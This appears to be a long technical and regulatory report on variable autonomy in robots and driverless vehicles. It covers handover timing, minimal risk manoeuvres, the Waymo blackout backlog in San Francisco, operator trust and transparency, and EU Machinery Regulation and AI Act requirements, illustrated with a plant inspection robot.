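Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, messages to and from the operator take 0.4 seconds in total, and the operator needs 8 seconds to take over. The robot travels 1 × (0.4 + 8) = 8.4 metres before the operator's first command takes effect. Halving the communication delay would shorten this distance by 0.2 metres, while halving the takeover time would shorten it by 4 metres. A plant that wants safer transfers of control might therefore gain more from better alarms and displays than from a faster radio link, unless the delay itself makes steering difficult.

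The specification limits the inspection robot to 0.3 metres per second in autonomous navigation, so it would travel about 2.5 metres in 8.4 seconds. The team can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles 5 metres ahead and the robot needs half a metre to brake, it can travel 4.5 metres before braking. Dividing that by 8.4 seconds gives a top speed of about 0.54 metres per second.

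A robot that stops as soon as it requests help avoids the problem, as long as stopping is safe.

### When stopping is not safe

The car industry's standard, SAE J3016, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. A vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that such a manoeuvre can still be unsafe. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. With another car following, a rear-end collision was highly probable even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

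The documents that Brettin and colleagues reviewed differ on what should happen when the connection fails. SAE J3016 leaves this case to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it does not count as reaching a minimal risk condition. BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remotely operated vehicles, requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre safely, and warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how the vehicle should perform it.

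They also differ on which part of the vehicle should perform the manoeuvre. The international standard ISO 23793-1 assigns it to the automated driving system, and explicitly not to a dedicated system. But the standard does not cover teleoperation, where the automated driving system may have requested help because it could not handle the situation.

### Remote control only where the robot can reach safety alone

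Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot drive through. It calls a remote operator, who steers it between the barriers, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer steer, and the automated driving system is in conditions that its designers excluded. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, in which the car might stop safely or hit a construction worker.

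To prevent this, they proposed in May 2026 that a person may operate the vehicle remotely only in conditions where it can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. They favour a separate on-board system built only for this manoeuvre. It does not have to complete the trip, so it could work in some conditions that the main driving software cannot handle.

For example, suppose the automated driving system can handle a motorway in dry weather but not in rain, while the separate system can bring the car to safety in both. The automated driving system drives in dry weather, and a remote operator takes over when it rains. If neither system can handle snow, nobody may operate the car in snow, however good the connection is. The authorities could permit the car to use that motorway in summer but not in winter.

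Earlier approaches concentrated more on the connection. Some researchers planned routes through areas with good coverage and slowed the vehicle where it was poor. Others kept a clear corridor ahead of the vehicle for braking. Brettin and colleagues still consider measuring coverage useful, but argue that no operator can guarantee a connection that depends on other companies' masts and on how many people are using the network. Under their rule, a lost connection would interrupt the trip without making the vehicle unsafe.

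The rule has a drawback. Companies often promote remote operation as a way to go where automation cannot, but a system that can reach safety alone in rain, roadworks and heavy traffic itself needs advanced automation. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would amount to SAE Level 4, at which a vehicle needs no human as a fallback. They have not built or tested the system, and one of them works for a company that develops remotely driven vehicles. They also suggest that exceptions to the rule might be justified, such as rescuing people in a disaster.

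The proposal suits the inspection robot better than it suits cars. The robot moves at half a metre per second with nothing following it, so it can often reach safety just by stopping. Stopping might not be enough on a ramp, in a doorway or near a strong radiation source, and the plant could ban remote driving there unless the robot can back out by itself. This rule also reveals a mistake in the earlier specification, which lets only the operator stop the robot during remote driving, so nobody would have permission to stop it if the signal failed. The team should let the software stop the robot whenever the operator's signal disappears, and list the places where it should retreat instead.

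### When many robots need help at once

So far, the operator has had only one robot to look after. Suppose the plant has 20 robots and two operators, and each robot requests help once an hour for two minutes. The requests take up 40 of the operators' combined 120 minutes each hour, or 33% of their time. Even then, if the requests come at random, about one in seven will arrive when both operators are busy.

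Now suppose dust from a damaged duct interferes with all the robots' lasers, and requests increase fivefold to 100 an hour. These need 200 minutes of work, which is 167% of the operators' capacity. The operators can handle only 60 requests an hour, so if the robots keep sending requests at the same rate, the queue grows by 40 an hour.

In practice, a robot waiting for help does not send new requests, so the queue would eventually level off, but only because many of the robots had stopped. With these numbers, about 12 of the 20 robots would be working at any time, 2 would be getting help and 6 would be waiting, for about six minutes each. If one of the waiting robots were blocking an exit, the delay could be dangerous.

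Four operators would reduce the load to 83%. Two could keep up if they handled each request in less than 72 seconds. The plant could also prevent some requests, for example by alerting all the robots to the dust and sending them back to their charging stations. But a plant that based its staffing on an ordinary day's figures would see operators idle two-thirds of the time, and might well decide it had too many.

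### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

A surge like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis, had designed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a vehicle requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. The agent gives advice and does not steer, but the vehicle waits for an answer. The software therefore hands authority over one decision to a person while keeping control of the driving.

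Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days later, reported that the vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but acknowledged "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

The company's later filing to a state regulator and the city's reply give this sequence of events:

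| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and the vehicles cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo vehicle delays it; it arrives 40 minutes late |
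| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped vehicles |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the vehicles still had to park or return to their depots. Stanford CIS noted that some were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the agents treat each vehicle as a separate case.

In the filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the vehicle was recorded as unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, and some had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the 1,593 figure overstates the effect of the backlog. Some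 public accounts have also mistaken the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

The city's evidence is incomplete because its staff were too busy to record everything. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The same surge had therefore overloaded both the channel the vehicles used to get answers from Waymo and the hotline used by the people trying to move them.

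Waymo has not published enough data to calculate the load on its agents that day. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. If the whole fleet were on the road, the agents would be fully occupied once vehicles needed an average of 1.4 minutes of help per hour. That capacity may be plenty on a normal day, when most vehicles need no help, but it leaves little room for hundreds of vehicles that need help for the same reason.

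### What the company and the regulators did

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled at a hearing in January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. In March, the company apologised to the city's supervisors but would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

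Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its vehicles ask less often. These changes address the cause of this surge, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause a different one. Waymo nevertheless maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's rulemaking.

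Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each vehicle did roughly what its designers intended when it stopped and sent a request for help. The fleet was not robust, because the designers' fallback for an unanswered request was to keep waiting, sometimes in the middle of traffic.

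The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes two that are relevant to such events. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The rules also set training and licensing requirements for remote staff. The DMV was already preparing them before the power cut, partly to carry out a 2024 law.

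The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, dealt with the matter more narrowly. When Waymo applied to expand its service, San Diego's public transport operator objected, citing the power cut. Commission staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions and approved the expansion in August. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the objections were outside the staff's authority and leaves broader policy to a separate rulemaking.

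The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found a "patchwork of safety practices" in remote assistance across the autonomous vehicle industry. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked the national road safety agency to investigate.

### Whether a shared guideline would have helped

The backlog formed because vehicles stopped and requested help when they were unsure, so a general guideline telling them to do this would not have prevented it. TS 8200 had been available for 20 months and covered the cost of transferring control and the uncertainty involved. However, it is voluntary, and a team could carefully consider the cost of each transfer without considering what would happen if hundreds of vehicles needed one at once.

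A more specific guideline probably would have helped. It could require a company to test its remote assistance against a surge of requests with a common cause, set a maximum wait for an answer, and give each vehicle a way to clear the junction when that time runs out. A realistic test of this kind should have revealed the problem before the power cut. San Francisco has similarly asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies would have to test with the city.

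It is less clear that the lack of a guideline caused the failure. Waymo could have run such a test without one, and it had some warning. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the company's hotline five times during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response. Waymo may have mainly lacked a reason to act, in which case a voluntary guideline would have changed little.

The new rules only partly fill the gap. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, but the summary in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) includes no time limit or staffing level for requests from the vehicles. California also does not prescribe a common safety standard that might contain such requirements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* notes that no single overarching standard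 exists for automated driving, and requires each company to explain which standards and methods it used.

California's two regulators also count stopped vehicles differently. The Public Utilities Commission counts any stop of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without help. Under the DMV's new rules, companies report an "immobilization" only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. More than 96% of the stops in December ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so the DMV's immobilization reports would omit nearly all the stops in a similar event.

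## Showing who is in control and keeping trust calibrated

A transfer of control can also go wrong because the operator does not know it has happened. Suppose dust interferes with the inspection robot's distance sensors, and the software switches from shared control to remote driving. The only sign is a different word in the corner of the screen. The operator, who is watching the camera feed, steers close to a pipe and expects the software to turn the robot away, as it has all morning. The robot hits the pipe because the software does not correct the steering in remote driving.

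The operator relied on the robot too much only because they were wrong about its level of autonomy. The same trust would have been reasonable in shared control.

An unannounced change in the other direction causes needless intervention. If the software starts correcting the steering without notice, the operator may mistake the first swerve for a fault and steer against it. Announcing the change may not be enough. An operator who hears "autonomous navigation" while squeezing past a box, and cannot see the reason for the change, will probably take control back. If this keeps happening, they may disable the feature, which is the disuse that Methnani and colleagues' 2024 survey warns about.

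### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose the inspection robot must get through 100 passages. It can manage 80 by itself and would get stuck in the other 20, while the operator can drive it through all of them. The table shows the average results for four operators.

| When the operator takes over | Robot gets stuck | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 passages, chosen at random | 18 | 8 |
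| At 20 passages, chosen at random | 16 | 16 |
| At 40 passages, chosen at random | 12 | 32 |
| At the 20 difficult passages | 0 | 0 |

The first three operators trust the robot to different degrees, and each makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. The fourth avoids both kinds by knowing which passages are difficult. Yet the second and fourth take over equally often and might well report the same level of trust on a questionnaire. An average score cannot show that their trust differs in calibration.

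Variable autonomy makes trust harder to calibrate because the robot's abilities change with its autonomy level. The operator has to know the current level, what the software does at that level, and how well it performs in the present conditions.

Trust can also lag behind the robot's performance. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators took longer to return to autonomy after it recovered than they had taken to abandon it. On the inspection robot, a message that the dust has cleared might shorten the delay. But the same paper cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues which found that the robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate, had the largest influence on trust. A good display cannot make up for an unreliable robot, and it would worsen calibration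 if it raised trust in one.

### What each person needs to know

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. For example, displaying "remote driving" on the screen discloses the robot's level of autonomy, and adding "because dust is blocking the sensors" explains it.

The team could use the framework in Methnani and colleagues' 2024 survey to decide what to show and explain. It consists of five questions: what the human-robot team's mission is, who the stakeholder is, what to make transparent or explain to them, why they need it, and how to provide it. If the mission is to inspect valves along a corridor that other staff are using, the team might answer the other four questions as follows.

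| Stakeholder | What they need | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The current level, the reason for the last change, and what the software will do next | To know when to steer and when to leave the robot alone | A sound, the spoken name of the level, and a short reason on the screen |
| Maintenance engineer | Every change of level, with its trigger and the sensor readings before it | To tell a failing sensor from a difficult room | A searchable log |
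| Bystander | Whether the robot will stop for them | To decide whether to walk past | A light on the robot, a sign and a short site briefing |

Operators and engineers need different information about the same event. If the laser is slowly failing, the operator needs to know that the robot can no longer steer around obstacles, while the engineer needs the readings that show when the problem began. Those readings would only distract an operator who is driving.

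Bystanders are the easiest people to forget because they have no screen to show them who is in control. In shared control, the software can stop the robot when someone steps in front of it, but in remote driving the specification leaves this to the operator. A worker who has watched the robot stop for people all week in shared control could therefore trust it to do the same in remote driving, and step in front of it.

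The answers also depend on the mission. On a night inspection with the corridor closed, the bystander's row would matter much less, and the team might choose not to send the operator messages about people nearby.

The framework helps a team notice who it has left out, but the team decides the answers. Another team could answer all five questions just as fully and conclude that the operator needs only the name of the autonomy level.

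### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001 gives more definite targets, with separate transparency scales for five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The standard calls these steps levels, but "grades" is clearer because they are unrelated to levels of autonomy.

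For users, the grades work roughly like this:

| Grade | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation, such as a manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

Separate scales prevent a good score for one group from hiding a bad one for another. The inspection robot could get grade 3 for its operator and 0 for the people in the corridor. Maintenance engineers have no separate scale and would most naturally count as users, although they need quite different information from the operator.

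None of the grades for users specifically mentions a change in the level of autonomy. A robot with an excellent manual could earn grade 1 and still change levels without telling the operator. At grade 3, the operator could ask why the robot had stopped avoiding pipes, but only after noticing the change. Grade 5 should cover changes of level along with everything else, but constant commentary could distract an operator who is trying to steer. The highest grade is therefore not necessarily the best for this job, and the standard lets whoever specifies the system choose the target grade.

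NASA requires operators to be notified of mode changes in safety-critical operations, but grade 3 does not. The plant could reasonably adopt both requirements, so that the robot announces each change and can explain it on request. The plant would still have to decide how loud, early and detailed the announcements should be.

### Trust in a robot that can take over

The most direct evidence on trust in variable autonomy comes from the 2021 experiment in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. Twenty people each drove a simulated robot to a disaster victim and back five times, ten under human initiative and ten under mixed initiative. In each run, noise degraded the robot's laser readings for 30 seconds, and the operator had to compare pairs of shapes for another 30 seconds.

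After every run, the participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. Two were about trust in the robot, two about trust in themselves, and two about whether they and the robot understood each other's intentions. The table gives the average scores after the first and fifth runs.

| | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the robot** | 4.35 to 4.55 | 4.60 to 4.90 |
| **Trust in oneself** | 4.15 to 4.70 | 3.75 to 4.50 |
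| **Shared understanding** | 4.25 to 4.70 | 4.15 to 4.80 |

All three increases were statistically significant under mixed initiative (p = 0.034 for trust in the robot and 0.01 for the others), but none was under human initiative. The increases in the two groups differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the groups' scores across all five runs did not differ significantly, so these results do not show that mixed initiative builds trust faster. The experiment does suggest that software can take control without destroying trust, at least when it performs well.

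The trust ratings cannot show whether trust was calibrated, because nobody compared them with the robot's performance in each situation. The questions also combined trust in the robot's driving with trust in its decisions about when to take over. An operator of the inspection robot might trust its driving but hardly trust it to decide when to take over.

The results on shared understanding are more useful for designing a display. Under mixed initiative, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other changed the autonomy level less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). Understanding the robot may have prevented needless changes, or people whose runs went smoothly may have concluded that they understood it. Ten people are too few to say much about either.

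Trust was also related to a personality trait called locus of control, the degree to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Under human initiative, people who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67), but there was no such correlation under mixed initiative. Nobody in the sample scored at the other end of the scale, so the result may not apply to people who attribute events mostly to luck or to others. Still, two operators could trust the robot to different degrees when looking at the same display, so it is risky to attribute every difference in trust to the interface.

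The experiment announced every change of level with an alarm, a synthetic voice naming the new level and a notice on the screen. Participants also had 20 to 25 minutes of training, which included a basic explanation of how the software decided to take over. Every participant received both the announcements and the explanation, so there is no way to know how much either contributed.

### When more autonomy raises or lowers trust

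In their taxonomy of autonomy, Kim and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results on autonomy and trust. In one, 40 people exercised with a small humanoid robot. Half chose their own exercises, and for the other half the robot chose and gradually learned their preferences. The more autonomous robot scored higher on average for trust in the working relationship (2.80 against 1.99, p = 0.003). In the other, a qualitative field study of an autonomous cleaning robot in public, more autonomy was associated with less trust.

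Kim and colleagues attribute this to different meanings of autonomy: the exercise study seems to measure how little a person intervenes, while the field study seems to measure the robot's cognitive abilities. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the exercise robot also made decisions. A statistical analysis in the exercise study linked the higher trust to the impression that the robot was competent, which is close to a judgement about its cognitive abilities.

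The people were also in different positions. Those exercising had volunteered to work with the robot, and a bad choice would mean a few dull minutes for them. People who meet a cleaning robot in public have not agreed to interact with it and may just want it out of their way. *Robocalypse?*, a study by Julia Stapels and Friederike Eyssel, found that university students hoped robots would be useful and good company but feared for their privacy and their own autonomy. Which feeling is stronger may depend on whether the robot is helping people or blocking their path.

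The word "trust" also has several meanings. The exercise study adapted a questionnaire about the therapist-client relationship, which covers common goals more than physical safety. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots and found that 10 did not define it and about 10 others used their own definitions. They argue that this lack of clarity about how to define and measure trust helps explain contradictory findings.

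A team should therefore be wary of claims that autonomy increases or reduces trust in general. The inspection robot's operator might welcome autonomous navigation because it saves effort, while a maintenance worker in the same corridor might find it alarming, and both could be right about how the robot affects them.

### Asking, explaining and working together

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, separated the effect of control from the effect of explanation. Twenty people aged 23 to 70 sat solving dot-to-dot puzzles about a metre behind a line of red tape. Pepper, a humanoid robot, had to cross the line to scan their work. It asked for permission to cross in two conditions and crossed without asking in the other two. It explained why it needed to cross in only one condition of each pair. Everyone experienced all four conditions,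 in varying orders.

People trusted the robot more when they had more control, but the explanations had no significant effect, so a good message may not make up for a sudden change of autonomy level. Two details of the experiment limit these findings. The researchers had told participants that no robot should cross the line, so when Pepper crossed without asking, it broke a rule as well as acting independently, and either could have reduced trust. In that case, the explanation also came only after Pepper had crossed, when it was too late to object.

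The inspection robot's team could design it to explain a change of control before making it. A warning such as "Sensors failing, remote driving in five seconds" would give the operator time to prepare. If the explanation came afterwards, the robot might already have hit a pipe. In an emergency there may be no time for a warning, so the robot would also need a safe way to stop.

Verhagen's experiments, mostly in simulated environments, suggest something similar. When a decision was morally sensitive, people preferred being more involved to having a more autonomous agent. The experiments also gave early evidence that working jointly with an agent helps people calibrate their trust more accurately, perhaps because they see up close what it can and cannot do. If this holds for robots in a plant, new operators should spend time in shared control before they supervise autonomous navigation, so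 that they can feel where the software swerves too late.

Verhagen also found that people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. That seems desirable if they have the time and authority to act on the explanation. But a warning one second before a collision could leave the operator feeling responsible for something they could not prevent, even if the log later showed that they were not in control.

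One of the thesis's designs, a system for firefighting robots, keeps people involved without making them steer. The robot proposes intermediate destinations and explains each one while driving towards it. On the inspection robot, this would let the operator spot a bad destination before the robot reached it. This approach would suit a slow robot in a corridor better than one that has to react immediately.

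### Trust and moral stakes as conditions for a change

Displays and explanations help people adapt to the robot's level of autonomy, but the level could also adapt to people's trust, as Nicola Webb and Edmund Hunt propose in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. They divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. If an inspection robot changes level for a good reason but without notice, people might still trust its capability but stop trusting its predictability.

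Their central idea is that trust has to be good enough for the situation. An operator may trust a robot enough to let it drive down an empty corridor but not past an injured colleague. When trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, for example with an explanation, or give a person more control so that the job requires less trust in the robot. If people trust the robot too much, it can warn them about its limits.

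The written concept of operations would settle much of this before the mission. It would state the conditions for changing the level of autonomy, especially where the software makes the change at a measurable threshold. It would also define when the robot must report uncertainty or pass a decision to a person. In Webb and Hunt's example, a robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave should hand that choice to a human teammate.

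The plant could write a similar rule requiring the inspection robot to stop if someone is lying in the corridor, alert the operator, and wait for the operator's decision before resuming its route. An assessor could test this with a dummy. The rule depends on the software recognising a person on the floor, so the plant would need to know how often the software fails to do so.

Deciding whether to change the autonomy level is easy for the unreliable drone near civilians and the slow rover in an empty building, but harder for a trusted robot near civilians. Webb and Hunt argue that a person should take more control in situations that require more trust than a robot can or should have, but they do not say at what point a situation does. For an unreliable robot in an empty building, the plant might sensibly allow autonomy anyway, since a failure would only waste time and operators would otherwise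 have no chance to see whether the robot had improved.

A more serious difficulty is that an operator's trust can fail to match the robot's reliability. If the autonomy level depends on the operator's trust, an overconfident operator will keep an unreliable robot at a high level. The proposed measures could make this worse. Webb and Hunt suggest that frequent reliance and few interventions may indicate strong trust, but an operator who has stopped watching also intervenes rarely. It would be safer to base the highest permitted level on the robot's record at the task, and to use signs of distrust only to lower it or to start a conversation with the operator.

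Researchers have tried one measure in an experiment with 22 people, who each worked with two mobile robots in an area of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. At one point, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication, and the robots stopped coming when called. "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," one participant said. A robot that stood nearby without responding was especially frustrating.

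This measure would not work for the inspection robot, because its operator sits in a control room. The plant would need other signs, such as how often the operator overrides the software or checks its route. But the operator would probably feel the same frustration as the participants. If the robot has lost its link or is waiting for an answer, the operator's screen should show this, because otherwise a robot that is waiting safely looks the same as one that is ignoring its orders.

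The scheme is still an outline, and its creators acknowledge that the measures of trust need more evidence. The written rules are the most usable part, because a plant can adopt them without estimating anyone's trust in real time. The plant can also consult them after a failure. For example, if the robot entered an occupied corridor while navigating autonomously, the plant could find out whether someone had broken a rule or nobody had written one.

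### Poor interfaces or missing guidelines

None of these experiments links poor trust to a lack of guidelines. They varied who had control, what the robot explained and how people worked with it, or observed how trust developed with practice, all of which are features of a design or its users. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* comes closest, with a remark that its interface followed only basic guidelines on transparency. Trust was high, but the study did not compare this interface with one that ignored the guidelines.

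A lack of guidance does not adequately explain why some robots change autonomy level without telling the operator. NASA requires an announcement in safety-critical operations, and IEEE 7001 provides a scale for explanations. The suppliers of these robots have overlooked available advice, so another document repeating it might have little effect.

Signals are different, because they work only if people agree on what they mean. Suppose one supplier's robot shows a green light when the software is driving, and another's shows green when a person is. Even if each interface were clear, well tested and explained in its manual, a worker who meets both robots in the same corridor could still step in front of the wrong one. The lack of agreement would cause the mistake, and neither supplier could prevent it by improving its own design.

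Sounds can cause the same problem. The alarm in the 2021 experiment was the same one pilots hear when the autopilot disconnects, but it sounded at every change of autonomy level, including changes to autonomous navigation. A participant who was a pilot might have thought that such a change had turned autonomy off, until the voice named the level.

Webb and Hunt make a related case for standardising the approach within fields such as the emergency services, where people may have to work with an unfamiliar robot at short notice. They have no time to learn how it behaves, so they rely on what they know about similar robots. The argument is weaker for a plant with one robot and two permanent operators, who can learn almost any set of signals.

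Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether inconsistent signals across robots cause mistakes. They could train people to read one robot's lights and sounds, then give half of them a second robot with the same signals and the other half one with different but equally clear signals. Both groups would have to judge, at unexpected moments, who was in control and whether the robot would stop. If the group with different signals made more mistakes, the difference would measure the effect of inconsistency separately from the effect of a bad interface.

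## Meeting legal requirements and recording who was in control

If the inspection robot injures a worker who misread its signals, the authorities will ask whether the robot complied with the law, and an insurer or court will ask who was in control. Both questions are harder to answer for a robot with variable autonomy, because changing its autonomy level can also change which rules apply and who is responsible.

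### Which machines the EU rules cover

The main EU law for the robot is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It sets health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine or putting it to use. A plant that builds a robot for itself counts as the manufacturer. According to the *EU AI Act and Machinery Compliance Dossier*, the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The older Machinery Directive applies until then.

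The Regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations only if complying could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. An ordinary inspection robot would therefore have to comply, but the plant might claim the exclusion for a robot that holds a cooling valve open after an accident, since a compulsory stop could make the accident worse.

Military machines and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are also exempt. Many robots in the literature on variable autonomy fall into these groups. Their designers may never have had to consider the Regulation, but a company that turns one of these designs into a product will have to.

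### Driver or supervisor

The Machinery Regulation has one set of rules for remote-controlled machines and another for autonomous mobile machines. The inspection robot can be either, depending on its level of autonomy.

| | Operator drives remotely | Robot drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's legal role** | Driver, responsible for the robot's movement | Supervisor, who need not watch all the time |
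| **What the operator may do** | Steer | Stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position |
| **Protecting people nearby** | The robot signals its movements, or has other means of protecting people from impact | Barriers enclose the area, or the robot detects people and obstacles, or both |
| **If the signal fails** | The robot stops automatically and immediately | The robot may not operate unless the supervisory function is active |

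The operator's legal role therefore changes from supervisor to driver when they take over the steering, even if they stay in their chair. The Regulation describes both roles in some detail, but its rules for mobile machinery do not cover the change between them. They set no warning time and do not require a check that the operator is ready.

Shared control fits the left-hand column better because the operator guides the robot remotely. But the software can also turn the robot away from a pipe, so in practice it is partly responsible for the movement. The safest approach is for a robot in shared control to meet both sets of rules, by detecting people and by stopping when it loses the operator's signal.

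The right-hand column shows two problems with the team's specification. The specification allows autonomous navigation in "mapped corridors with nobody in them", but a corridor that happens to be empty is not an enclosed area, so the plant would have to fit barriers or rely on the robot's ability to detect people. It also sets no limit on the radio delay in autonomous navigation. The Regulation requires a supervisory function "where relevant", and a robot with such a function may not operate while the function is inactive. A ten-minute loss of signal would probably make it inactive, but it is unclear whether a ten-second loss would, since the supervisor need not watch continuously.

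### Losing the signal

Researchers often justify variable autonomy on the grounds that a robot can carry on by itself when the connection fails. On a strict reading, the Regulation rules this out for much of the inspection robot's work. The robot has to stop if the connection fails during remote driving, and it may also have to stop if this happens during autonomous navigation.

The robot could stop first and then switch to autonomous navigation, but this is also difficult to justify. A person must deliberately restart a stopped machine unless it is in automatic mode and restarting creates no hazard. The inspection robot was being driven remotely when it stopped, so its software would have to switch it to automatic mode before the exception could apply.

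Under the Regulation, a failed connection must also not lead to a hazardous situation, so a robot that stops in a doorway people need as an exit could satisfy one requirement and break another. The rules on emergency stops allow "safeguard movements", which might have let the robot move a short distance out of the way, but those rules do not apply to travelling.

The earlier suggestion that software should change the autonomy level only when it loses contact with the operator therefore needs a legal as well as a technical justification. The team could limit the retreat to a short, fixed movement out of the doorway and explain in its risk assessment why stopping in the doorway would be worse. It should not assume that the robot is allowed to finish the inspection.

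### Selecting a mode

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine needs a mode selector if its modes require different protective measures or work procedures. The operator must be able to lock the selector in each position, and each position must correspond to one mode. A manufacturer may instead use another selection method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The chosen mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop.

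This suits human initiative well, since the operator turns the selector to "remote driving" and the robot stays in that mode. It suits mixed initiative badly, because locking the selector is no use if the software can still change the mode. The team could add a "variable" position in which the software may choose the level, but that position would arguably correspond to three modes.

A better solution is to make the protective measures as similar as possible across levels. If the robot detected people and stopped for them at every level, the team could argue more strongly that changing the level does not change the mode in the legal sense. Consistent stopping would also protect a worker who expects the robot to stop because it has stopped all week. The argument could still be challenged, since steering and supervising are different work procedures.

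Another rule prevents two people from controlling the robot from different places at once. If there is a control desk and a tablet in the corridor, using one must disable the other, except for the stop controls. This makes a log more useful because only one person could have been driving at any given time, but it does not establish whether that person or the software was steering.

The Regulation sets requirements for machines that have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The second phrase seems to describe variable autonomy, but the first is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. Machines that meet both conditions must explain to operators what they are going to do and why, stay within their defined task and space, and record safety-related decisions. A robot that changes its level of autonomy at a fixed threshold is probably not covered,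 even though its operator needs an explanation just as much.

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, where it means that systems have some degree of independence from people. The phrase may not refer to changes of level, so a team that searched the law for it could easily mistake the definition for rules about its robot.

### When the AI Act counts the robot as high-risk

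The AI Act sets its strictest design requirements for high-risk systems. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, identify two main ways AI in a robot can count as high-risk, one based on the product and the other on how people use it.

The product route has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that software can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger someone. The inspection robot's software might fall into these categories:

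| Software on the robot | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that detects people and stops the robot | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| A learned control switcher | Probably | Its purpose may be efficiency, but a late or wrong change could leave nobody watching for people |
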